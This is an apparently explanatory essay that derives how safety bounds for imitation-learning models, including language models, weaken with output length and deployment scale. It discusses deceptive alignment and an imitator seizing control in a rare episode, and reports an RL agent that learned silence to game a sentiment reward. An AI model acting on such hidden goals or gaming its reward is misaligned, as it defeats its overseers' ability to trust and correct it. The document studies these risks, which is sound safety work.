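# How safety bounds inherited from a human demonstrator scale with output length, episodes and deployed copies

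## What an imitator inherits from the human it copies

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns how to act from records of somebody else acting. Engineers have used it to steer cars, fly helicopters and control robot arms, often because showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a reward that would produce it. Language models also imitate in the first stage of their training, when they learn to continue human text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what the writer put next.

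People do some harmful things rarely and others never, so a system that imitates a person closely enough should also do them rarely or never. This safety argument depends on how close the imitation is. Developers measure closeness one piece of text at a time, but the harm comes from whole outputs, and a popular model writes a great many of those, with many copies running at once. A difference too small to notice in one piece of text may matter a good deal across all the copies' outputs.

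### Policies, episodes and harmful events

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history so far. The demonstrator is the human, or group of humans, whose behaviour is recorded, and the imitator is the learned policy meant to act as the demonstrator would. Most papers call the demonstrator the "expert", which is a little misleading because the demonstrator need not be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), for example, lets the expert be any policy. An episode is one run from a starting prompt or state to its end. Its horizon, T, is the number of actions in it, and its trajectory is the full record of actions and observations.

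The simplest way to build an imitator is behaviour cloning. The learner looks through the policies it can represent and picks the one that gives the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest probability. Next-token prediction, the standard way of training a language model on text, is a special case, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain. A token is the word or fragment of a word that the model emits at each step. Treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation in which the model acts. The only effect of an action is to add its token to the end of the text. The probability of a whole output is then a product of T token probabilities:

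π(a₁ … a_T | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · π(a_T | x, a₁ … a_T₋₁)

where x is the prompt and each a is a token. During training the earlier tokens in this formula come from a human. In use they come from the model itself, mistakes included.

A harmful event, B, is the set of all trajectories that count as a particular harm. For a coding agent, B might contain every session in which the agent wipes a customer's database, and for a chatbot, every conversation in which it talks somebody into taking a dangerous dose of a drug. People choose B, and they define it over whole trajectories because harm can seldom be found in a single token. A threat, for example, can run over three sentences that contain no threatening words.

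### How good is a good imitation?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter apply the safety argument to the worst harm, human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human on both counts, and "easily distinguishable from one". Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, they conclude that it probably won't do this, and that anyone who disagrees needs to explain carefully how training would go wrong.

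Most of the paper responds to six such stories. In the best known, deceptive alignment, a goal-directed subroutine inside the network imitates faithfully during training so that it can pursue its own ends after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would be useful during training only for approving whatever the imitating part of the network produces. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so the updates that improve prediction should gradually remove the subroutine. They acknowledge that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

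Even if all six replies succeed, they only remove particular reasons to expect a bad imitation, without establishing how close a good imitation is to the human. A system could behave exactly as a human would in all but one episode in a billion, and in that one episode seize control. It would still be a superb imitation by any test that samples its behaviour, since a judge who read a million of its episodes would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing the bad one. The seizure of control is easily distinguishable from human behaviour, but the policy as a whole is not. The informal argument moves from the act to the policy, and that step requires quantifying how good the imitation is.

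Cohen and Hutter could fairly answer that a good predictor's errors look like odd word choices, and that there is no reason for them to add up to a coup. That may well be right, but it is an additional claim about where the errors fall, and it does not follow from the imitator's closeness to a human.

There is also disagreement about how safe the human demonstrator would be. Vasco Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter objected that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. A reply held that few people want such power and that those who gain power do so gradually, so a faithful imitator would do likewise. The commenter disagreed and guessed that well over a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. A safety guarantee depends on how the demonstrator would behave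 with the imitator's prompts, tools and powers. There is plenty of evidence about that for ordinary office work, but very little for world domination.

### The additive bound

The missing number has a standard definition. Write P for the probabilities of trajectories when the demonstrator acts, and Q for their probabilities when the imitator acts, starting from the same mix of prompts in the same environment. Then for every harmful event B,

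Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any single event. Since B is an event, Q(B) and P(B) differ by at most this distance, which proves the bound. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same step to carry a probability over from one model of the world to another.

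The imitator's probability of causing a harm is at most the human's probability plus an error term, the total variation distance between their behavior. Suppose the human would cause the harm in one episode in 10,000 and the distance is 0.001. The imitator then causes it in at most eleven episodes in 10,000, and ten of those eleven come from the error term. For harms that people rarely commit, the bound therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the imitator matches the human.

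The total variation distance alone cannot give a tighter bound, because the bound holds with equality for the event containing every trajectory that is more likely under the imitator than under the human. Rohatgi and colleagues state an equivalent result for functions that score trajectories between 0 and 1. The imitator's largest possible shortfall against the human, over all such functions, equals the total variation distance. Real harms may lie far from this worst-case event, in which case the bound overstates the danger, but the distance alone cannot be used to determine whether they do.

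A transcript often doesn't determine whether harm follows, because the outcome depends on what a reader does with the advice. The version with scores also covers this case. If each trajectory's score is the chance that it leads to harm, the same inequality holds for the average score, provided only that the world responds to a given output in the same way whether a human or a machine wrote it.

Total variation also gives "easily distinguishable" an exact meaning. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a judge sees one trajectory from the human or one from the imitator, and the judge must say which it was. The total variation distance determines the error rate of the best possible judge, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) observes, and that judge is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. At a distance of 0.001, the judge is right 50.05% of the time. Almost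 anyone would call that indistinguishable, but the bound still allows one harmful episode in a thousand.

The bound is reassuring only if the human is safe, meaning that P(B) is small for the prompts and powers in question. Today's assistants are also not pure imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base model.

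### Three ways to measure the gap

Total variation is the distance that the bound needs, but training does not minimise it directly. Two other measures do most of the work in learning theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities. For a choice among finitely many options, such as the next token, *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) gives all three as sums, which amount to:

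- TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
- KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]
- H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the squared Hellinger distance. Without that factor, H² ranges from 0 to 2. Total variation and Hellinger distance are symmetric, but KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

Developers train language models to minimize log loss, the average of −log Q over the tokens that humans wrote. This loss exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the human's distribution and Q is the model's. Because log loss has no upper limit, one very surprising token can dominate the average. Foster and colleagues therefore state their learning guarantees in Hellinger distance, which is bounded.

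Two small cases, each a single choice between two actions, bring out how differently the three behave.

In case (a), the human never takes the forbidden action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The probabilities of the safe and forbidden actions are (1, 0) for the human and (0.999, 0.001) for the imitator. Each entry differs by 0.001, so half the sum of the differences is 0.001. With the human first, only the safe action contributes to the KL divergence, which is log(1/0.999), or about 0.0010005. With the imitator first, the KL divergence is infinite because it includes the term 0.001 × log(0.001/0). The squared Hellinger distance is (1 − √0.999)² + 0.001, and almost all of it comes from the forbidden action.

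In case (b) the human chooses 50/50 and the imitator 51/49. Each probability differs by 0.01, so the total variation is 0.01. The KL divergence with the human first is 0.5 log(0.5/0.51) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.49), or −0.00990 + 0.01010. The two terms nearly cancel, leaving 0.0002.

| | (a) never, against 0.001 | (b) 50/50, against 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| KL, human first | 0.0010005 | 0.00020004 |
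| KL, imitator first | infinite | 0.00020001 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00100025 | 0.00010001 |
| Hellinger | 0.0316 | 0.0100 |

The gap in case (b) is ten times larger than in case (a) by total variation, but ten times smaller by squared Hellinger distance. This is because when the imitator shifts probability between things the human already does, the first-order changes cancel, so KL and squared Hellinger grow with the square of the shift, and a small shift adds very little to either. When the imitator puts probability on something the human never does, nothing cancels, and both grow in proportion to that probability.

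Case (a) is the more worrying one for safety, and it is also the normal case for language models. They typically draw each token from a softmax, a formula that gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. If there is any text that the demonstrator would never write, a model that samples from the unmodified softmax has a positive probability of writing it. KL with the imitator first is then infinite, whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so it can't distinguish a bad imitator from an excellent one. KL with the human first stays finite, but in case (a) it depends only on the 0.001 of probability that the safe action lost. It would be the same if that probability had gone to a harmless spelling mistake that the human never makes.

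Standard inequalities bound total variation in terms of these measures. Foster and Rakhlin prove that TV² ≤ H² ≤ KL. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is sharper. In case (b), with the human first, it gives 0.0100, which is almost exactly right. In case (a) it gives 0.0224, which is 22 times too large. Someone who knew only the KL divergence in case (a) could guarantee only that the chance of the forbidden action is at most 2.2%, when the true figure is 0.1%.

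### When a bound is vacuous

Mathematicians call a bound vacuous when it is true but excludes nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a paper on how well prompts chosen using a few examples work on new ones, gives the example of an upper limit above 100% on a classifier's error. The additive bound becomes vacuous once P(B) + TV(P, Q) reaches 1, since no probability exceeds 1.

Sometimes a safety bound is uninformative because of the inequality used to derive it, not because of the imitator. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality is vacuous for any KL divergence of 2 nats or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL), stays below 1 for any finite KL divergence. It gives 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10 nats, but a guarantee that the probability of catastrophe is at most 99.998% has no practical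 value. A guarantee can stop being useful long before it becomes vacuous, and where that happens depends on how bad the harm is and how often the system runs.

Our running example is a company that releases one million copies of a model. The copies are frozen, meaning that their weights no longer change during use. Each copy runs 1,000 episodes of 1,000 tokens, and each episode is about a page and a half of English. That makes a billion episodes and a trillion tokens.

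Suppose the human would never cause the harm, and the total variation distance between the human's episodes and the imitator's is 0.001, as in case (a). The additive bound then guarantees that, on average, at least 99.9% of episodes are free of the harm. Over a billion episodes, it still permits an average of a million harmful ones. During training, developers see an average loss per token rather than the distance between whole episodes, and each episode gives the imitator a thousand chances to depart from the human, one at each token.

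## How a gap per token grows over a whole output

Suppose the human's and the imitator's next-token distributions are at most ε apart in total variation at every point in a text. To see how far apart the two can be after T tokens, we can run both on the same prompt and arrange their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. Probabilists call this a coupling.

For a single token, the procedure starts with the smaller of the two probabilities that the human and the imitator give each token in the vocabulary. These smaller values are the overlap between the two distributions, and they add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. With probability 1 − TV, the human and the imitator both get the same token, drawn in proportion to the overlap. Otherwise, each gets a token drawn from what is left of their own distribution after subtracting the overlap. Each still picks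 every token as often as it would alone, and the two picks differ with probability TV, which is at most ε.

Then move on to the next token. As long as the two have agreed they share a history, so they agree again with probability at least 1 − ε, and they agree on all T tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. The imitator's text can be harmful while the human's is harmless only if the texts differ. Therefore

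TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

The last step uses the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Here there are T events, one for each place where the two texts could first split.

One odd token may leave the imitator with a history that no human would have written, where its training gives it little guidance. The bound already allows for this by counting every run that splits from the human as a possible harm, whatever happens afterwards. Only the first split matters, and it always happens at a history that the human could have produced, so the gap only has to be small on average over human-written histories, where developers can measure it.

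In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an imperfect expert who follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts from a noise distribution. A trajectory of T steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^T, which is about one in 23,000 when η is 0.01 and T is 1,000. They prove that if a learner sees only recordings of this expert, the number it needs to match the clean policy grows exponentially with T.

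In the running example, an episode has 1,000 tokens. If the gap is 0.001 per token rather than per episode, the union bound for a whole episode is 1, which rules nothing out. The sharper formula gives 0.632. Over a billion episodes, that permits 632 million harmful ones, compared with one million for a gap of 0.001 per episode.

### Adding up the divergence

Log loss tracks KL divergence, which adds up over a text in a particularly simple way. Since the probability of a whole output is a product of token probabilities, the ratio between the human's probability and the imitator's is a product of T ratios, and its logarithm is a sum of T logarithms. Averaging over texts that the human writes gives the chain rule:

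KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(π*(· | hₜ) ‖ π̂(· | hₜ)) ]

Here π* is the human's policy, π̂ is the imitator's, and hₜ is the human-written history before token t. If the divergence per token averages κ nats, an output of T tokens has a divergence of exactly Tκ. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, contrast this with squared Hellinger distance, which obeys only an approximate chain rule in which the distance between whole sequences is at most seven times the sum of the distances per token.

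Pinsker's inequality then turns the total into a bound on the distance between whole outputs:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(Tκ/2).

This bound grows with the square root of the length T rather than in proportion to it. The square root of a small number is larger than the number itself, so the bound starts high. It reaches 1 at T = 2/κ.

### Linear and square-root growth

The two small cases from earlier, (a) the forbidden action and (b) the 51/49 choice, now pictured as a coin toss, show when to use each bound. In both cases, the choice is repeated T times independently.

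| T | (a) true distance | (a) Pinsker | (b) true distance | (b) Pinsker | (b) coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.248 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | vacuous | 0.683 | vacuous | 1.000 |

In case (a) the coupling bound is exact. Because a single forbidden action proves that the imitator was acting, and each step is a new chance to take one, the distance grows almost in proportion to T until it nears 1. Foster and colleagues give the corresponding bound for behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert: the lost reward is at most proportional to the horizon times the error rate per step. They also cite Ross and Bagnell's proof that this step of the analysis is tight for an environment with only three states, so the factor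 T can't be removed without further assumptions.

In case (b) a judge can't identify the coin from a single toss and has to count heads. After T tosses the biased coin has produced 0.01 × T extra heads on average, but chance alone moves the count by about 0.5 × √T. The average excess is therefore about 0.02 × √T times the chance variation. After 100 tosses the true distance is about 0.08. Pinsker's inequality gives a close bound of 0.10, while the plain union bound, 100 × 0.01, has already reached 1.

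Case (b) starts ten times further from the human than case (a), but case (a) has overtaken it by a hundred steps. For safety, the kind of gap matters more than its starting size. Deleting a database takes only one bad command, so the probability of it accumulates as in case (a). In case (b), the imitator's probabilities differ from the human's by the full distance only for events such as "more heads than tails", which depend on a faint pattern spread over the whole text, and few harms depend on such a pattern.

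A real model will have both kinds of gap, and the average loss lumps them together. Someone who knows both ε and κ can take the smaller of the two bounds, but training reports contain neither number directly. (Other inequalities do better when the harm is extremely rare under the human.)

### Estimating the gap for real models

A model's log loss on human text is κ plus the entropy of that text, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect imitator would face. Developers know the loss but have to estimate the entropy, usually by training many models of different sizes and extrapolating to an infinitely large one.

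In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of several hundred models with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If E equals the entropy of the text, the other two terms add up to κ. The same team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the fit gives a κ of 0.227 nats per token, or 0.247 with the rounded constants in the published text.

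Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by recovering 240 data points from the colours in one of the original figures. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats and lowers κ for Chinchilla to 0.157.

Models have improved since then. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured losses on English web text collected in August 2026, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on much of it. They report losses in nats per byte, or roughly per character, because models split text into tokens differently. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, and their best estimate of the floor is 0.317, a difference of 0.016 nats per byte. One of their tokenizers averages about 4.7 bytes per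 token on these passages, which gives a κ of 0.08 nats per token.

| Estimate | κ, nats per token | Pinsker's bound reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit, rounded constants | 0.247 | 8 tokens |
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit, full precision | 0.227 | 9 tokens |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.157 | 13 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, best estimate of floor | 0.08 | 26 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, lowest floor in range | 0.35 | 6 tokens |
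| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, highest floor in range | 0 | never |

Taken literally, then, the guarantee runs out after about ten tokens for Chinchilla and within a sentence or two for the best of these models. To keep Pinsker's bound below 1 for a 1,000-token episode, κ would have to be under 0.002 nats, about forty times smaller than the 2026 estimate. (This holds κ fixed as T grows; training on longer outputs might shrink it.)

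### How uncertain are these estimates?

The gap is very uncertain because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers, one of which, the floor, nobody can observe. In the 2024 refit, the standard error on the floor is 0.03 nats, about a fifth of κ. The 2026 range for the floor ran from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte before Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut it off at 0.334, because the floor can't be higher than a loss that some model has achieved. So the fitted curves alone don't rule out that the best model has no gap at all.

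Curve fitting is part of the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative curves that match published training runs at least as well as the standard method's curve. On four such data sets, the alternatives gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. In a simpler example, the near-best fits form a long, curved region in which floor, coefficient and exponent trade off against one another, so a lower floor with a slower decline looks much like a higher floor with a faster one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out of the formula changes the exponent fitted to six Pythia models by nearly a factor of two.

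The estimated floor also depends on the formula used. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla formula, which yields a substantial floor, with a formula called Farseer, which yields one close to zero. If the floor were zero, the model's entire loss would be a gap. The argument for a near-zero floor is that a long enough stretch of text occurs only once in a data set, and so has only one recorded continuation. This seems to be the wrong measure for imitation, because the programmer who wrote that continuation might well have written another, and a good imitator should spread its probability accordingly.

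The floor also depends on the kind of human text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports fitted limits for one model, OLMo, of 2.2 nats per token on Wikipedia, 2.4 on general web text and 3.3 on poetry. An estimate of κ from web pages describes how well a model imitates the people who write web pages. It may be quite wrong for the person a developer has in mind as the safe demonstrator.

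Averaging the predictions of several models gives a lower bound on their average gap without requiring an estimate of the floor, the entropy of the text. The combined prediction still can't have a loss below that entropy, so any loss the averaging removes must have been part of the models' gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed, which cut the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. The average gap of the three was therefore at least 0.011 nats per byte, and for a gap that large Pinsker's bound is vacuous within 185 characters. This result holds for these models wherever the floor lies, but they are far smaller than the best ones.

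### Detectable text and dangerous text

The human and the imitator are probably far apart over long texts, so the looseness of Pinsker's inequality is probably not the only reason these bounds are vacuous. The total variation distance between them can never shrink as a text gets longer, because a judge can ignore the extra tokens. If the squared Hellinger distance between their next-token distributions is at least h² > 0 after every history, the total variation distance over T tokens is at least 1 − (1 − h²/2)^T. This tends to 1 as T grows, so a good enough judge who reads enough text will tell the two apart almost every time. Even for the 51/49 coin and a fair one, the distance is more than 0.99 after 100,000 tosses.

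Language models do show such a difference. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave 19 base models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. At each step they compared a model's entropy, which is its average surprisal (negative log probability) on its own next token, with its average surprisal on the next token of the human continuation. Surprisal was higher on the models' own text and rose as the text went on, while on human text it stayed level or fell slightly.

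A judge with access to the model could use this by scoring how improbable a passage is under the model. Cao and colleagues report averages over 5,000 samples, not how often such a judge would be right about a single passage. But the difference grows with length, and an average over more tokens is usually steadier, so the judge should do better on longer passages. Bigger models barely reduce the mismatch for prose. The fitted exponents for prose are close to zero, and even with an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, lowers the entropy, and in the largest models it now lowers it too far, so a judge would look for text that is too predictable.

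Sampling methods can also make a model's output easier to distinguish from human text. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step to improve the text. Suppose a human writer would choose one of the dropped tokens at 5% of steps. A 100-token human passage then avoids them all with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, while the model's passage always does. The total variation distance between the two is therefore at least 0.994. KL(human‖model) is infinite, and the κ estimated from the training loss no longer describes the system in use.

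None of these signs is a harm. Earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues does associate the rise in entropy with more errors in the text, but rambling prose is much less serious than a catastrophe. Total variation covers every event, including a detector correctly classifying the text as machine-written, and for language models that event alone may account for nearly all of the distance.

Over a whole output, a dangerous imitator can be closer to its human demonstrator in total variation distance than an imitator that is as safe as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator puts two spaces after half of all full stops, at random, and one imitator always puts one space but otherwise matches the demonstrator perfectly. After twenty sentences the distance between them exceeds 0.999999, although the imitator is exactly as safe as the demonstrator. A second imitator matches the demonstrator's punctuation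 but takes a forbidden action with probability one in a million at each token. After 1,000 tokens its distance from the demonstrator is only about 0.001, and the forbidden action accounts for all of it.

Some evidence from real models suggests that a model can imitate human text more closely without becoming less harmful. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained on much less text. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's log loss is lower by about 0.08 nats, as much as the whole remaining gap in the 2026 estimate. Yet an automatic toxicity classifier gave 25,000 unprompted Chinchilla samples an average score of 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. People write plenty of toxic text, so there is no reason to expect a better imitator of the internet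 to produce less of it. The comparison doesn't show how either model behaves on harms that the people who wrote its training text would never commit.

A more useful guarantee would need a distance that ignores style. Suppose a fixed program rewrites every text in plain standard English before anybody acts on it, while keeping harmful texts recognisably harmful. The additive bound still holds for the rewritten texts. Their two distributions can't be further apart than those of the originals, and may be much closer, since the double spaces and odd word choices are gone. But log loss doesn't measure this new distance. Many originals lead to the same rewritten text, and finding its probability requires adding up the probabilities of them all. In the extreme case, the program would reduce each text to a single word, "harmful" or "harmless". The distance would then be exactly the difference between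 Q(B) and P(B), which is the quantity we wanted to bound.

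## Bounds for harms that are very rare under the human

Suppose the human would cause some harm in one episode in a billion. A perfect imitator would then cause it about once in the running example's billion episodes. For an imitator at a total variation distance of 0.001 per episode from the human, the additive bound permits a million and one harmful episodes. If the human caused the harm a thousand times less often, the bound would still permit about a million.

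A bound benefits from the human's care only if its error shrinks as the human's own probability of harm, p = P(B), gets smaller. For a harm with p of one in a billion, the surprisal under the human, log(1/p), is 20.7 nats. Several of the bounds below stop giving a useful guarantee when the gap between imitator and human reaches this surprisal.

### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

Suppose that after every history, the imitator gives no action more than (1 + ε) times the probability that the human gives it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and of the environment's responses, and the responses are equally likely whoever is acting. So the imitator gives each trajectory of T actions at most (1 + ε)^T times the human's probability. Adding up over the trajectories in B gives

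Q(B) ≤ (1 + ε)^T · P(B).

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 2.7. The expected number of harmful episodes across the whole deployment would then be less than three, whereas a total variation distance of 0.001 per token allowed 632 million. But the factor grows exponentially with T. It is about 22,000 at 10,000 tokens and reaches a billion at about 20,700 tokens, where the bound becomes vacuous. If the human never commits a particular harm, the bound for that harm stays at zero however long the output is, because any multiple of zero is zero.

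This condition is much stricter than a small total variation distance, because it applies to even the rarest tokens. If the human writes a token with probability 10⁻⁸ and the model writes it with probability 10⁻⁶, the total variation distance hardly changes, but the ratio is 100. That one token uses up 4.6 of the 20.7 nats, as much as 4,600 tokens at a ratio of 1.001. If the human never writes the token, the ratio is infinite for any model that samples from an unmodified softmax. Nobody could check the condition directly, because no realistic amount of human text would be enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁸ from zero.

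Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove a version of the bound that allows exceptions. If the imitator has only probability δ of producing a trajectory whose ratio Q/P is above e^K, then Q(B) ≤ e^K · P(B) + δ.

The 51/49 coin shows how much this can help. Its ratio for heads is 1.02, so the worst-case factor over 1,000 tosses is 1.02^1000, or about 400 million. That bound allows an event with a probability of one in a billion under the fair coin to happen 40% of the time under the biased coin. But only a run of 1,000 heads has that ratio. Fewer than one in a billion of the biased coin's runs have a ratio above e⁴, or about 55, so the version with exceptions limits the event to about 56 in a billion. The true worst case is close to that limit. A fair coin gives 595 or more heads in about one in a billion runs, and the biased coin does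 so in about 41 in a billion.

Allowing exceptions doesn't help with a forbidden token. Its ratio is infinite, so its whole probability counts toward δ, which is an additive error.

### KL divergence with the imitator first

KL(Q‖P) is the average of the log ratio over the imitator's own behaviour, so it can be small even if a few ratios are large. To turn it into a bound on one event, merge all trajectories into two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. With q = Q(B), this gives

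KL(Q‖P) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The right-hand side is at least q log(1/p) − log 2, because the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is at most log 2. Rearranging,

Q(B) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log 2) / log(1/p).

For a harm with probability one in a billion under the human and a divergence of 1 nat, the simple formula gives a bound of 8.2%. Solving the first inequality numerically for q gives the exact limit, 5.9%. At 0.01 nats, the simple formula gives 3.4%, while the exact limit is 0.08%. The formula is a poor approximation here because the log 2 term is much larger than the divergence.

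Even the exact limit is far weaker than a limit on every trajectory's ratio. If no trajectory has a log ratio above 1 nat, the harm happens at most 2.7 times in a billion, but if only the average is limited to 1 nat, it can happen 59 million times in a billion. An imitator could match the human's harmless behavior exactly in 94% of episodes and cause the harm in the other 6%. Each harmful episode would have a log ratio of nearly 18 nats, but the average over all episodes would be about 1.

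Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proves that both kinds of limit become vacuous when the allowance reaches log(1/p). At smaller allowances they differ greatly. At half that allowance, the KL limit still permits the event about half the time.

KL(Q‖P) adds up over tokens by the same chain rule, except that the histories now come from the imitator. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the bound becomes vacuous after about 20,700 tokens, the same length as for the ratio.

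### Hellinger distance

Let D be the Hellinger distance between the human's and the imitator's trajectories. List the square roots of the imitator's probabilities for all the trajectories in B, and treat the list as a vector. Its length is √Q(B). The human's vector has length √P(B), and the two vectors are at most D apart. By the triangle inequality √Q(B) ≤ √p + D, so

Q(B) ≤ (√p + D)².

When the human never causes the harm, the bound is D². In case (a), where the imitator takes a forbidden action with probability 0.1%, the bound is 0.100025%. Pinsker's inequality gave 2.2% for the same case because that calculation didn't use the fact that the human never takes the action.

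A bound of D² can be a large improvement on the additive bound. At D = 0.01, the total variation distance can be as large as 1%, as in the 51/49 coin example, but a harm with a probability of one in a billion under the human can rise to at most 0.0101%. However, the bound is almost the same for a harm that the human never commits (0.01%), because √p is only 0.00003 for the one-in-a-billion harm.

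The approximate chain rule for squared Hellinger distance implies that the limit on D² grows only in proportion to the length of the output. The bound for a harm the human never commits therefore also grows only in proportion to length.

### The direction that training controls

Log-loss training reduces KL(P‖Q), with the human first, and not the KL(Q‖P) that the bound above needs. KL(P‖Q) does limit rare harms, but only additively. Merging trajectories into two outcomes again, now for a harm that the human never commits, gives KL(P‖Q) ≥ log[1/(1 − q)], so

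Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^−KL(P‖Q).

For small divergences, the right-hand side is roughly the divergence itself. At p = 10⁻⁹ the limit is practically the same, and making the harm even rarer doesn't lower it. The table compares what each kind of gap allows for a harm that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the human.

| Size of gap, K | Every ratio at most e^K | KL of K, imitator first | KL of K, human first |
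|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.01 in a billion | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 1 nat | 2.7 in a billion | 5.9% | 63% |
| 10 nats | 1 in 45,000 | 52% | 99.995% |
| 20.7 nats | vacuous | vacuous | nearly 100% |

With the human as the first argument of the divergence, keeping the probability of such a harm below one in a thousand in a 1,000-token episode would require a divergence of about a millionth of a nat per token. That is 80,000 times smaller than the 2026 estimate of 0.08 nats for the best model, but 500 times larger than the divergence Pinsker's inequality would require.

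Measuring KL(Q‖P) directly would require knowing how likely the human was to write each text the model produces. We can routinely calculate such probabilities for a model, but we have no direct way to obtain them for a person.

The direction of the KL divergence matters even more in reinforcement learning, where the usual penalty for straying from the imitator is KL(proposed‖base), with the proposed policy being the one in training and the base policy being the imitator. Imitation has made KL(trusted‖base) small, where the trusted policy is the human's. Cohen and colleagues show that both divergences can be small even when KL(proposed‖trusted) is not. Suppose the trusted policy takes some action with probability 0, and the base and proposed policies both take it with probability ε/2, for any positive ε up to 1. Then KL(proposed‖base) is 0 and KL(trusted‖base) is below ε, but KL(proposed‖trusted)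 is infinite.

They also note that the KL divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of its divergences at each step, and they advise developers to think about the total. A small limit per token can allow a drastic change in behaviour. In their experiment, an agent whose base policy was the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking to a simulated student, and it was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a limit of 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens, or less than 0.08 nats per token, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score every time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because the base model assigns a higher probability to silence once a transcript already contains several silences.

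By the exact formula, 20 nats would let an event with a probability of one in a billion under the base model happen in 97% of episodes. With 10 nats the agent still moved a good way towards silence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training text has a teacher who behaves like this. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human text while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates it. (Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the human would do.)

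### Near access-freeness

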